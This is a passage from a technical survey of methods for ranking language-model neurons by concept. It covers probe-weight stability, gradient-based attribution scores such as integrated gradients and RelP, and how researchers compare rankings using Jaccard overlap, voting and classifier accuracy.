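| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
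| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

L1 weights were the worst of the five methods for choosing one neuron and the best for choosing eight. One would expect this because training sets the weights jointly, so neurons with large weights tend to complement each other, but the neuron with the largest weight need not be the best one alone. The differences are small, but the comparison understates how much the methods can differ, because the initial filter by difference in means, which kept 1,024 neurons per layer, would have removed a neuron like E.

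They also describe a sixth method, adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe with an elastic-net penalty, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with ever smaller sets. Retraining reduces the problem of split weights. If B and its copy B′ each have a weight of 1 and the procedure drops one, the other's weight rises to about 2 in the next round. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this method for studying a wide range of k, the difference in means when speed matters most, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is needed.

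Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a broad property of the text, such as being Python code. In larger models, probes needed fewer neurons on average, although the trend varied by property. Not every property had a sparse representation. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to distinguish true from false factual statements with 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting the model's response to an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself.

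A sparse probe's errors help show what its neurons respond to. If precision is low and recall is high, the neurons probably respond to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns when the concept is French text.

### How stable an L1 selection is

Blicharz and Grunwald measured how much an L1 selection changes when the training texts change. For each of six text generators, they drew 15 samples of human and AI-written texts, trained an L1 probe on each sample, and computed the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets. They repeated this for different sample sizes and penalty strengths. Their software sets the penalty through a parameter C, which is inversely proportional to the penalty's strength.

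The table gives most of their results for GPT-4 text, with the average number of selected neurons in brackets. A dash means the probe selected no neurons.

| C | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts | 5,000 texts | 7,500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | – | 0.69 (8) | 0.81 (18) |
| 0.002 | – | – | 0.68 (3) | 0.69 (28) | 0.80 (44) |
| 0.005 | – | 0.43 (9) | 0.51 (29) | 0.68 (65) | 0.75 (80) |
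| 0.01 | 0.31 (9) | 0.36 (29) | 0.49 (54) | 0.60 (97) | 0.68 (123) |
| 0.02 | 0.25 (29) | 0.36 (53) | 0.43 (82) | 0.51 (143) | 0.63 (179) |
| 0.05 | 0.21 (57) | 0.28 (88) | 0.31 (134) | 0.41 (232) | 0.54 (283) |

At C = 0.005, the overlap rises from 0.43 with 1,000 texts to 0.75 with 7,500. At an overlap of 0.75, two sets of 80 neurons share about 69. For a given sample size, stronger penalties give smaller but more stable sets. Blicharz and Grunwald chose C = 0.005 and 7,500 texts because, among the settings that selected at least 50 neurons, this one had the highest overlap for the least stable generator, which was GPT-2 at 0.68.

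Along a row of the table, the probe selects more neurons as the number of texts grows, because the loss is a sum over examples and the same penalty has relatively less effect. A fairer comparison is between settings with the same product of C and the number of texts. Four settings have a product of 10, and each selects 28 or 29 neurons. Their overlaps are 0.25 with 500 texts, 0.36 with 1,000, 0.51 with 2,000 and 0.69 with 5,000. So for a set of this size, the selection from a few hundred texts is mostly due to chance.

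Part of this increase comes from overlap between the samples. The pool contained about 10,000 texts per generator, so two random samples of 1,000 share about a tenth of their texts, and two samples of 7,500 share about three quarters. Selections from separate samples would probably agree less than those in the right-hand columns.

To obtain a more reliable set, Blicharz and Grunwald trained 15 probes on different subsets of the 7,500 texts and kept the neurons that at least 12 probes selected. For GPT-4 text, each probe selected about 74 neurons. Together, the probes selected 106 different neurons, of which 60 met the threshold. Consistent selection doesn't show that the omitted neurons are uninformative. If B were slightly less noisy than a near-copy, an L1 probe could select B every time and never the copy, even though both would indicate sports almost equally well.

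### Settings to report

To reproduce a probe-weight ranking, a reader needs details of the probe as well as the items listed earlier for any ranking. A report of the ranking should state whether the researchers trained one probe per concept or a single probe for all labels and, if they trained a single probe, how they merged its weights. It should also give the type and strength of the penalty, how they chose the strength, and whether the loss is a sum or an average over examples, because the effect of a given λ or C depends on this.

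The report should also give the training algorithm, its starting weights and its stopping rule. Durrani and colleagues, for example, stop after ten passes through the data, when the weights may not have converged. For a Gaussian probe, the report should instead give the prior and the selection criterion.

The report should give the number of non-zero weights. If there is too little data to draw independent samples, it should also give the share of examples that the samples have in common, so that readers can judge how much of the overlap between the sets of selected neurons to discount.

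## Scores that estimate a neuron's effect on the output

A neuron can get a large probe weight, or a high score based on size or contrast, even if the rest of the model doesn't use it, because these measures are computed from activations alone. To find the neurons the model uses, researchers therefore score each neuron by its effect on a particular prediction. The direct method is to set the neuron to zero, run the model again and record the change. For the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, this would take 458,752 extra runs per prompt. Gradients can be used to estimate the change for all the neurons at once.

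### Activation times gradient

Choose a number F that the model computes, such as the log-probability of "slept" as the next word, and treat it as a function of one neuron's activation. If the activation on a prompt is a, zeroing the neuron lowers F by F(a) − F(0). The gradient F′(a) is the rate at which F changes per unit of activation near a. Extending the tangent line from a back to zero gives

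F(0) ≈ F(a) + F′(a)(0 − a), so F(a) − F(0) ≈ a F′(a)

The product on the right is called activation times gradient. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) use this derivation in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back through the layers, give every neuron's score. A positive score means the neuron supports the chosen output. Some researchers rank neurons by the signed score and others by its absolute value.

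The table of invented neurons doesn't show how later layers use them. Suppose F rises by 0.01 per unit of A and by 0.5 per unit of B, does not depend on C, and falls by 2 per unit of D. At the neurons' mean activations on sports, the scores are 3 for D, 1 for B, 0.1 for A and 0 for C. A no longer ranks first, because later layers hardly use it.

If F rose by 0.5 per unit of A instead, A would score 5 and rank first again, although its activation is nearly the same on every topic. To score only what is particular to sports, one can replace zero with another baseline, such as the neuron's mean activation on the other topics. With that baseline, A's score is (10 − 10.1) × 0.5 = −0.05.

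For an MLP neuron with activation a and output vector w, the gradient of F with respect to a is w · g, where g is the gradient of F with respect to the residual stream just after that MLP. The activation-times-gradient score is therefore a(w · g). Activation times output-weight norm uses only the length of w, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that raises F from one that writes in a direction with no effect on F. Activation times gradient also cancels the arbitrary scale factor in SwiGLU layers, including its sign, because multiplying the activation by c divides the gradient by c.

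### Curved functions and integrated gradients

The tangent line gives a poor estimate if F bends between a and zero. Suppose the probability of "slept" is 1/(1 + exp(−3a)) and the neuron's activation is 2. Zeroing the neuron would reduce the probability from 0.9975 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 2, where its gradient is 0.0074, so the estimated drop is only 2 × 0.0074 ≈ 0.015.

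Using the log-probability does not help here, since the estimate is again 0.015 and the true drop is 0.69. The log-odds are exactly 3a, which is linear, so their estimate of 6 is correct. When a concept involves a choice between two outputs, such as "slept" and "sleeps", the difference between their logits (the model's scores for tokens before it converts them to probabilities) is therefore a safer target than a probability. It avoids the curvature from converting logits to probabilities, but not the curvature from the layers between the neuron and the logits.

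Integrated gradients deals with curvature by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline a₀ to the actual activation a:

IG = (a − a₀) ∫₀¹ F′(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) dt

For a single neuron this equals F(a) − F(a₀) exactly. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points. In the example, ten equally spaced points ending at a = 2 give 0.42, and more points bring the result closer to 0.50.

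Computing integrated gradients one neuron at a time would take more work than zeroing each neuron, so the method saves work only if many neurons' activations change together along the path. Their scores then add up to the effect of the joint change, but a neuron's score can differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. Suppose F is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Zeroing either neuron leaves F unchanged, and activation times gradient is 0 for both. Zeroing both reduces F from 1 to 0, and integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5.

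"Integrated gradients" refers to several procedures. Arora and colleagues describe one, conductance, which moves the model's input from a baseline to the actual input and follows the neuron's activation along the way. Another moves the activations themselves. A report that uses integrated gradients should state the version and the baseline.

How much the averaging helps depends on the task, though the two comparisons here don't cover single neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and measures how well the model's behaviour is preserved when only the top-ranked parts are kept. On subject-verb agreement, activation times gradient scored 1.10 to 1.26 and integrated gradients 1.10 to 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, activation times gradient scored 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.91 to 1.20. But in a benchmark on connections between such parts, Arora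 and colleagues list an average error of 0.08 for a plain gradient method and 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients.

### A gradient through a simplified model

Arora and colleagues rank neurons with RelP, which changes how the backward pass treats the model's nonlinear parts. It holds constant the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. The model is then linear except for the multiplication inside gated MLPs, where multiplying activation by gradient counts the output twice. For example, if both factors equal x, the output at x = 3 is 9, but x times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. These changes don't affect the model's predictions, and a ranking takes one backward pass instead of the ten that Arora and colleagues used for integrated gradients.

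The two methods were compared on the subject-verb agreement task described earlier, using the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms as the target. Neurons were ranked on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and the top k were tested on 40 new pairs. The first test kept only the top k neurons, which should preserve the model's preference for the correct verb. The second replaced only the top k with their mean activations, which should remove that preference.

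With integrated gradients, passing these tests took somewhat more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This is strong evidence that a gradient ranking can find a small set of neurons that controls a grammatical choice. However, the sentences came from templates, and agreement has an unusually clear pair of outputs to compare.

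Arora and colleagues also scored neurons on 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling one high-scoring neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most questions.

### How far gradient scores agree

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compares several gradient rankings of the MLP neurons in Pythia-1B. It uses 400 sentence pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and the target is the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

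| Rankings compared | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | not given |
| RelP with a baseline of zero and with the other sentence as baseline | 50 | 944 |
| RelP with and without effects that pass through other MLPs | 42 | 356 |

The two methods in the last row also measure different effects. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream and attention, or indirectly, by changing what later MLPs compute. Counting both kinds of effect leaves the top of the ranking mostly unchanged but replaces about two thirds of the top 1,024 neurons. The 18 neurons that Yao and colleagues finally kept were ranked in the top 35 by RelP, with or without indirect effects, and by integrated gradients.

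For this task, the choice of gradient score has little effect on which neurons make the top few dozen but a large effect on which make the top thousand. All the rankings used the same sentences, target and model, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the top neurons are right. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the neurons by changing their activations.

### From one prompt to a concept

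Each score described so far is for one prompt and one target output. To rank neurons for a concept, a researcher needs many prompts, a target output for each, and a rule for combining the scores. Three simple rules applied to the same scores can each rank a different neuron first.

| Neuron | Scores on ten prompts | Mean | Mean absolute score | Prompts with a score above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
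| X | 0.1 on all ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Y | 2 on one, 0 on nine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 on five, −1 on five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Neuron Y ranks highest by mean score because it has a large effect on one prompt. Z ranks highest by mean absolute score, even though it pushes towards the target as often as away from it. X ranks highest by count because it has a small effect on every prompt.

Yamamoto and colleagues used a weighted sum to find neurons for cultural knowledge, such as what people in a given country eat. For each multiple-choice question, they estimated a neuron's effect on the probability of the correct answer at each token, took the highest score, and weighted it by that probability. They then subtracted the same sum for prompts that listed the answer choices but omitted the question, to remove neurons involved only in choosing an option. After they also removed neurons that merely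 process country names, about 8,100 neurons remained in Gemma 3 12B. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on new cultural questions from 64% to 38%, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 64%.

The total does not show how the effect varies between prompts. The top-ranked neuron, which is in an attention block, had a positive score on only 29% of the questions that Gemma answered with a probability above 50%. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neuron carries particular pieces of knowledge and does not signal "culture" in general.

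These scores require a target output, which also limits the concepts one can study. For past tense, "slept" versus "sleeps" is a natural choice, but no next word identifies sports news as clearly. One can ask the model to name the topic, but the ranking will then include neurons that help it answer questions of any kind.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, scored neurons by averaging activation times gradient over the prompts of each of seven tasks, which covered law, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all seven tasks shared 2,055 of their top 5,570 neurons, but in GPT-OSS-20B they shared none of their top 1,305. After the researchers excluded the shared neurons, zeroing a task's remaining top neurons mainly harmed that task.

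*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* gives three reasons for using activation times output-weight norm rather than gradients: it doesn't require choosing a target, gradients can be noisy and unstable, and it allows consistent comparisons of neurons across languages, types of input and datasets.

### Groups of neurons without labelled concepts

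Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measured what the gradient adds to a score based on activation size. Their method takes each prompt's most likely next token as the target and looks for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly score high together. It uses no labels, so the groups are tied to predictions rather than concepts such as past tense.

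One method scores the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt and keeps the top five in each layer. It links neurons that appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide the network into groups of at most 128 neurons. It sets aside a few "always on" neurons, which are among the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

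A group "explains" a held-out prompt if it passes three tests in the same layer or the same set of layers. The tests use KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from their original values and is 0 if they don't change.

1. Zeroing the group's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Zeroing all MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also gives at least 0.7.
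3. Zeroing all of them except the group and the always-on neurons gives at most 0.2.

So the group must be able to substitute for the MLP neurons in the tested layers. The rest of the model still runs normally, and "explained" doesn't mean the group accounts for the whole prediction.

Shilov and colleagues used each of eight scores to build groups from one million prompts, then tested all the groups on the same 852,263 other prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that the first 10,000 groups explained for each score. Groups were chosen one at a time, each time taking the one that increased this share the most.

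| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, target: the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, target: margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times output-weight norm | 2.74% |
| Activation size | 2.72% |
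| Standardised activation size | 2.53% |

As a control, they shuffled neurons within each layer between the groups found with activation times gradient. The shuffled groups explained 2.91%, slightly more than the groups from any score without a gradient. Weighting by the output norm made almost no difference, which suggests that the direction a neuron writes in matters more here than how much it writes.

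The result supports using gradients to find neurons that determine a prediction. It is weaker evidence about which score would best rank neurons for a labelled concept, and the tests favour scores aimed at the same prediction that the tests measure. Even with the best score, about 90% of prompts remained unexplained.

Shilov and colleagues also checked the scores against 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had found to carry out addition. They averaged the absolute scores over 256 addition prompts, and the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons known to be involved.

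Even an exact measurement of a single neuron's effect can mislead when other neurons can back it up. In one of the groups, six neurons in six layers promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". They were tested on 100 prompts, with all other MLP neurons in those layers zeroed except the always-on ones. Removing all six gave a mean divergence of 4.56, but removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. In that setting, a ranking by the effect of zeroing each neuron alone would place all six near the bottom. Not every group has such backups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

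### Scoring neurons from one concept vector

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) score neurons for a concept directly, without using gradients. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT-2 large, they average the last layer's activations over 2,000 hateful sentences and feed the average into the model as if it were an input token. They then zero each MLP neuron in turn and send the changed output of its layer straight to the model's final step. The neuron's score is the sum of the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of hateful words.

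NEAT uses one vector instead of 2,000 sentences, which divides the number of tests by 2,000. It still tests each of about 184,000 neurons, whereas activation times gradient would need only 2,000 forward and backward passes. Each NEAT test skips the later layers, which saves computation, but the score misses any effect a neuron has through those layers. The first layer never normally receives a vector from the last layer, so the neurons may respond to this vector differently than to real text.

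Kavuri and colleagues compared NEAT with seven other scores, none of them based on gradients. They zeroed each method's top ten neurons and measured the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences. It was 0.000005 with NEAT, 0.007 with activation size and 0.396 with activation times output-weight norm. Zeroing NEAT's neurons clearly had a very large effect, but it may have damaged the model in general, with little connection to hate. The average log-probability fell to −12.2, below the −10.8 that results from spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Only a test on harmless sentences could rule out general damage.

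Their gender experiment is more informative because it compares two sets of words. The score for male stereotypes is a neuron's effect on words such as "he" and "king" minus its effect on words such as "she" and "queen". Zeroing the top 11 neurons reduced the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. These neurons therefore affect one gender's words more than the other's. But the test classifies the model's answer as male or female by the total probability of each set of words, so a neuron that merely raises the probability of "he" in any text would produce the same result.

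## Comparing rankings by overlap and by classifier accuracy

The scores described so far put the four invented neurons in several different orders for sports.

| Score | Order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | A, B, D, C |
| Sum of differences over all pairs of topics | C, B, D, A |
| Sports minus the rest, with its sign | B, C, A, D |
| Absolute difference between sports and the rest | B, D, A, C |
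| Absolute difference divided by s | D, B, A, C |
| Weight in a linear discriminant | D, B, A, C |
| Activation times gradient, with the gradients assumed earlier | D, B, A, C |

Each of the four neurons comes first under at least one score. Neuron B is first only in the two rankings that use the raw difference between sports and the rest, but it is in the top two of every ranking. The table of means explains each order in this example, but in a real layer nobody knows the right order, so researchers compare rankings indirectly. They count the neurons that two top-k sets share, or train a classifier on a top-k set and measure its accuracy.

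### Two measures of overlap

If two top-k sets have m neurons in common, their shared fraction is f = m/k. The Jaccard overlap J divides m by the number of neurons in either set, which is 2k − m. For sets of equal size, each measure determines the other:

J = f/(2 − f) and f = 2J/(1 + J)

The top two neurons are A and B by mean absolute activation, and B and D by absolute difference. These sets share one neuron, so the shared fraction is 0.5 and the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. Papers use "overlap" for both measures, but the gap between them can be large. For example, a shared fraction of 0.66 corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.49.

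Both measures depend on k. The same two rankings have no neurons in common at k = 1 and all four in common at k = 4. Both measures also ignore the order within the top k. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, uses the full order. But most neurons in a layer have little to do with any one concept, and the correlation gives their order as much weight as the order at the top. Fan and colleagues compare only the top neurons for this reason.

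### What overlap to expect

Random sets also share neurons. If a layer has d neurons, each neuron in one random set of k has a probability of k/d of being in another, so two sets share k²/d neurons on average. For n sets, the expected number common to all of them is k(k/d)ⁿ⁻¹. With k = 100 and d = 768, two random sets share 13.0 neurons on average and three share 1.7. Antverg and Belinkov use these values as chance levels. The standard deviation for two sets is about 3, so they rarely share more than 20 neurons by chance.

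The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is about 0.07 for the top 100 of 768 neurons and 0.007 for the top 10. In the invented layer, two random pairs of neurons share one neuron on average, so the overlap between {A, B} and {B, D} is no higher than chance.

An above-chance overlap is weak evidence that two rankings agree when the sets are small and the model is large. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, L1 probes selected 10 of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 MLP neurons on one question-answering dataset and 4 on another. The two sets shared only one neuron, which gave a p-value of 0.0001. Random selection is also an unrealistic baseline for scores in raw units, because neurons whose activations vary widely can enter the top-k set for almost any concept. Repeating the ranking with shuffled labels or an unrelated concept gives a baseline that includes such neurons.

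The overlap between two scores is easier to interpret if we also know how much one score's ranking changes with the examples used. *RACE* (2026) reports this for neurons in Qwen3 4B scored on Python programming problems. The top 1% of MLP neurons from 100 problems had a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 with the top 1% from all 378. With 200 or more problems, every overlap for MLP neurons was above 0.89. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement between independent samples, because the smaller sets of problems were part of the full set. If two different scores overlap by 0.8 on 100 examples, sampling noise could account for most of their disagreement.

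### Overlaps in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from Probeless, from the weights of a linear probe and from the Gaussian probe. They used 156 settings, each a combination of a language, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers (2, 7 and 12). In every setting, the three rankings shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. Two shared neurons are enough to exceed that number, so the result shows only that the rankings are related.

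In most settings, the rankings from Probeless and the linear probe overlapped the most. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable because both methods look for neurons that separate the labels, Probeless through differences in means and the linear probe through a classifier. The greedy Gaussian method instead tends to skip neurons that repeat information.

The Probeless ranking was also the most consistent across languages (for example, Spanish and French shared 70 neurons for number). The linear ranking was less consistent, and the Gaussian ranking had almost no overlap between languages. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that this may be a weakness of the Gaussian ranking. Redundancy could also explain it. If several neurons carry the same signal, a small difference between two languages can determine which neuron a greedy search picks first.

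In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless rankings overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, and usually more, for every pair of settings, including those with different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that some neurons in XLM-R encode several attributes, but a few neurons with very wide activations would produce the same pattern. Repeating the comparison with standardised scores would help tell these explanations apart.

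### Scoring a ranking by votes

Fan and colleagues used overlap to evaluate rankings. They assume that neurons that several methods find are more informative than neurons that only one finds. On this assumption, a ranking is more trustworthy the more it agrees with the others.

They compared six methods: Probeless in its one-against-the-rest form, IoU, the weights of L1, L2 and elastic-net probes, and the Gaussian probe. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 768 neurons per layer. The concepts included 20 parts of speech, 10 labels for a word's place in a phrase and 3 labels for meaning. For each concept and layer, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each method and computed two scores.

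AvgOverlap is a method's average Jaccard overlap with the other methods. NeuronVote uses a Borda count, which assigns points by rank. With top-50 sets, the first neuron in each of the other methods' rankings gets 50 points, the second gets 49, and so on. The 50 neurons with the most points in total form a consensus set, and NeuronVote is the Jaccard overlap between that set and the top 50 of the method being evaluated.

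The table shows the averages for parts of speech in BERT.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random ranking | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random ranking scores as expected, given a chance level of 0.020 averaged over the three set sizes. Even the Gaussian probe scores well above chance.

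Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, with a maximum of 66% for Probeless and the elastic-net probe in BERT. A shared fraction of 66% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.49. The L2 probe shared at most 29% of its neurons with any other method in BERT, and Probeless and IoU shared at most 30% with each other, although both use activations directly. The AvgOverlap figures are much lower than 0.49 because they also include these pairs with less overlap.

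For parts of speech, Probeless had the highest NeuronVote score in every layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R. In BERT, the elastic-net probe scored higher than Probeless in 9 of 13 layers, counting the input embeddings as a layer. But the probe's score dropped from 0.512 to 0.391 between the last two layers, while Probeless's stayed at about 0.51. Fan and colleagues attribute such drops to strongly correlated neurons in the last layer, where a probe with an L1 penalty could select any of many nearly identical neurons.

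### What a vote cannot settle

A ranking's score in a vote depends on which other rankings vote. In the invented example, suppose we evaluate the absolute difference against a vote of three other scores: mean absolute activation, the pairwise sum and the discriminant weight. With 4 points for first place and 1 for last, B gets 9 points, D gets 8, A gets 7 and C gets 6. The consensus is B, D, A, C, the same order as by absolute difference. If two more variants of activation size also vote, both with the order A, B, D, C, then A and B rise to 15 points each and D only to 12. The consensus top two are now A and B, so at k = 2 the Jaccard overlap of the absolute difference with the consensus falls from 1 to 1/3, although the neurons and their activations have not changed.

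Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call such a group of similar voters a lobby. Three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty. To see whether this mattered, they compared Probeless with the elastic-net probe under each of the 15 groups of voters that can be drawn from the other four methods. Probeless scored higher with 12 groups, and the elastic-net probe scored higher with the other 3, which all included the L1 probe. The elastic-net probe's largest lead was 0.516 to 0.449, when the L1 probe was the only voter.

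However, Probeless may itself be close to the lobby. When the elastic-net probe was the only voter, Probeless scored 0.524 and the L1 probe 0.516, so Probeless resembled the elastic-net probe as much as the L1 probe did. Fan and colleagues treat this agreement as notable because the methods work so differently, but there is a mathematical reason to expect some of it. Consider a logistic-regression probe with all its weights at zero, trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If neuron j has a difference in means of Δⱼ, moving its weight away from zero in the better direction lowers the average loss at a rate of

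|Δⱼ|/4

As an L1 penalty weakens from a very high value, the first neuron to get a non-zero weight is the one with the largest absolute difference in means. Later choices also depend on what the neurons already in the probe explain, so the L1 ranking then diverges from the ranking by difference in means. The stronger the penalty, the more the agreement between the two rankings reflects their shared first choice.

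All the voters also learn from the same labelled examples, so they can all make the same mistake. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives an example, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It selected the top 100 features for reasoning in Gemma 3 4B by Cohen's d, by AUROC and by a frequency ratio, and the three sets overlapped substantially. Some overlap is unsurprising, since Cohen's d and AUROC tend to give nearly the same order. Yet most of the selected features responded to particular tokens or short phrases that are common in reasoning texts, and none of the three criteria identified a genuine reasoning feature. Better negative examples could expose such an error, which more votes on the same examples would miss.

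### L1 selection against AUROC

Blicharz and Grunwald found much lower overlaps than Fan and colleagues. For each of six text generators, they compared the BERT neurons that an L1 probe selected with those that individually separated human from AI-written text. A neuron entered the second set if its AUROC was above 0.7 or below 0.3 and the difference passed a strict significance test. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets was 0.05 to 0.19, and they concluded that the two criteria select largely different neurons.

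The sizes of the sets point to a different conclusion for most generators. Jaccard overlap cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one, and it reaches this limit when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. For sets of sizes a and b, the number of shared neurons is

m = J(a + b)/(1 + J)

The last three columns below come from applying these two rules to the published figures. The counts are approximate because the figures are averages over 15 training runs.

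| Generator | AUROC set | L1 set | Jaccard | Highest possible | Shared neurons | Share of the smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.127 | 0.15 | 64 | 86% |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 0.054 | 0.08 | 43 | 71% |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.139 | 0.21 | 45 | 71% |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.148 | 0.24 | 38 | 66% |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.185 | 0.53 | 17 | 45% |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.096 | 0.99 | 15 | 18% |

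MPT has the lowest Jaccard overlap, but about 71% of its L1 neurons are also in the AUROC set, compared with 9% for a random selection. For GPT-4, LLaMA, Mistral and MPT, the L1 probe mostly chose neurons that are good indicators individually, but it left out hundreds of other good indicators. This would make sense if many of the omitted neurons are near-copies of the chosen ones.

GPT-2 is the clearest case of real disagreement. The two sets are almost the same size but share only about 15 neurons. About 70 of the 85 L1 neurons therefore separate the two kinds of text only modestly alone, so the classifier probably gives them weight because they help in combination with others. Sampling noise cannot explain such a low overlap, because pairs of L1 selections for GPT-2 from different training runs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67, although those runs shared much of their data.

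Changing only the probe's penalty can have a similar effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* compared the neurons selected by an L1 probe with the same number of top neurons from an L2 probe. It also retrained the L1 probe on five resampled versions of each dataset.

| Dataset | L1 neurons | Jaccard between resampled L1 selections | Neurons shared with L2 | Jaccard between L1 and L2 |
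|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.05 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.14 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Switching the penalty changed which neurons were selected far more than resampling the data did. This is probably because the two penalties treat correlated neurons differently. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the L1 probe left out.

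### Different neurons, similar information

When neurons are redundant, two sets can contain different neurons and still carry much the same information. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons for medical hallucination by AUROC at different token positions. Even in the model with the highest overlap, the top 50 neurons at two positions had only about three in common. But the top 500 had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.95 by centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of activations place the same examples close together and has a maximum of 1. Random sets might also score high on this measure, because a few hundred random neurons in these models indicate hallucination almost as well as selected ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence for redundancy than for the ranking.

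Whether two rankings disagree can also depend on whether one compares neurons or attention heads. The two rankings of attention-head neurons in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* put different neurons first in three models. The two top neurons were in the same attention head in Gemma 4 E4B and E2B, but in different heads in Qwen3.5 9B.

A more direct check is whether a classifier built on one set of neurons works where another method or dataset selected different ones. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, the L1 selections for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared no neurons. Yet the probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, though the AUROC in the other direction was only 0.65. So the neurons selected on one dataset carried information about hallucination in the other, which could not be inferred from the overlap of zero.

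### The classifier test

To test how much information a top-k set carries, researchers usually train a new classifier on those k neurons alone and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. Repeating this for increasing k gives an accuracy curve for each ranking. A ranking that places informative neurons first should reach high accuracy with few neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov describe two pitfalls, the first of which is that this accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the neurons. Earlier studies had evaluated each ranking with the same kind of probe that produced it. If the Gaussian probe reaches 90% with its own ranking and the linear probe reaches 85% with its own, the difference could come from a better ranking, a better classifier or both.

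To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired both the linear and Gaussian classifiers with each of seven rankings: Probeless, linear, Gaussian, the reverse of each, and a random one. They trained all 14 combinations with up to 150 neurons in each of the 156 settings, and the accuracy curves fell into three patterns.

- In almost half of the settings, all three proper rankings beat the random ranking, which beat all three reversed rankings. This is how the test should behave.
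- In some of the others, the Gaussian classifier was so strong that, beyond a certain k, it did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own ranking.
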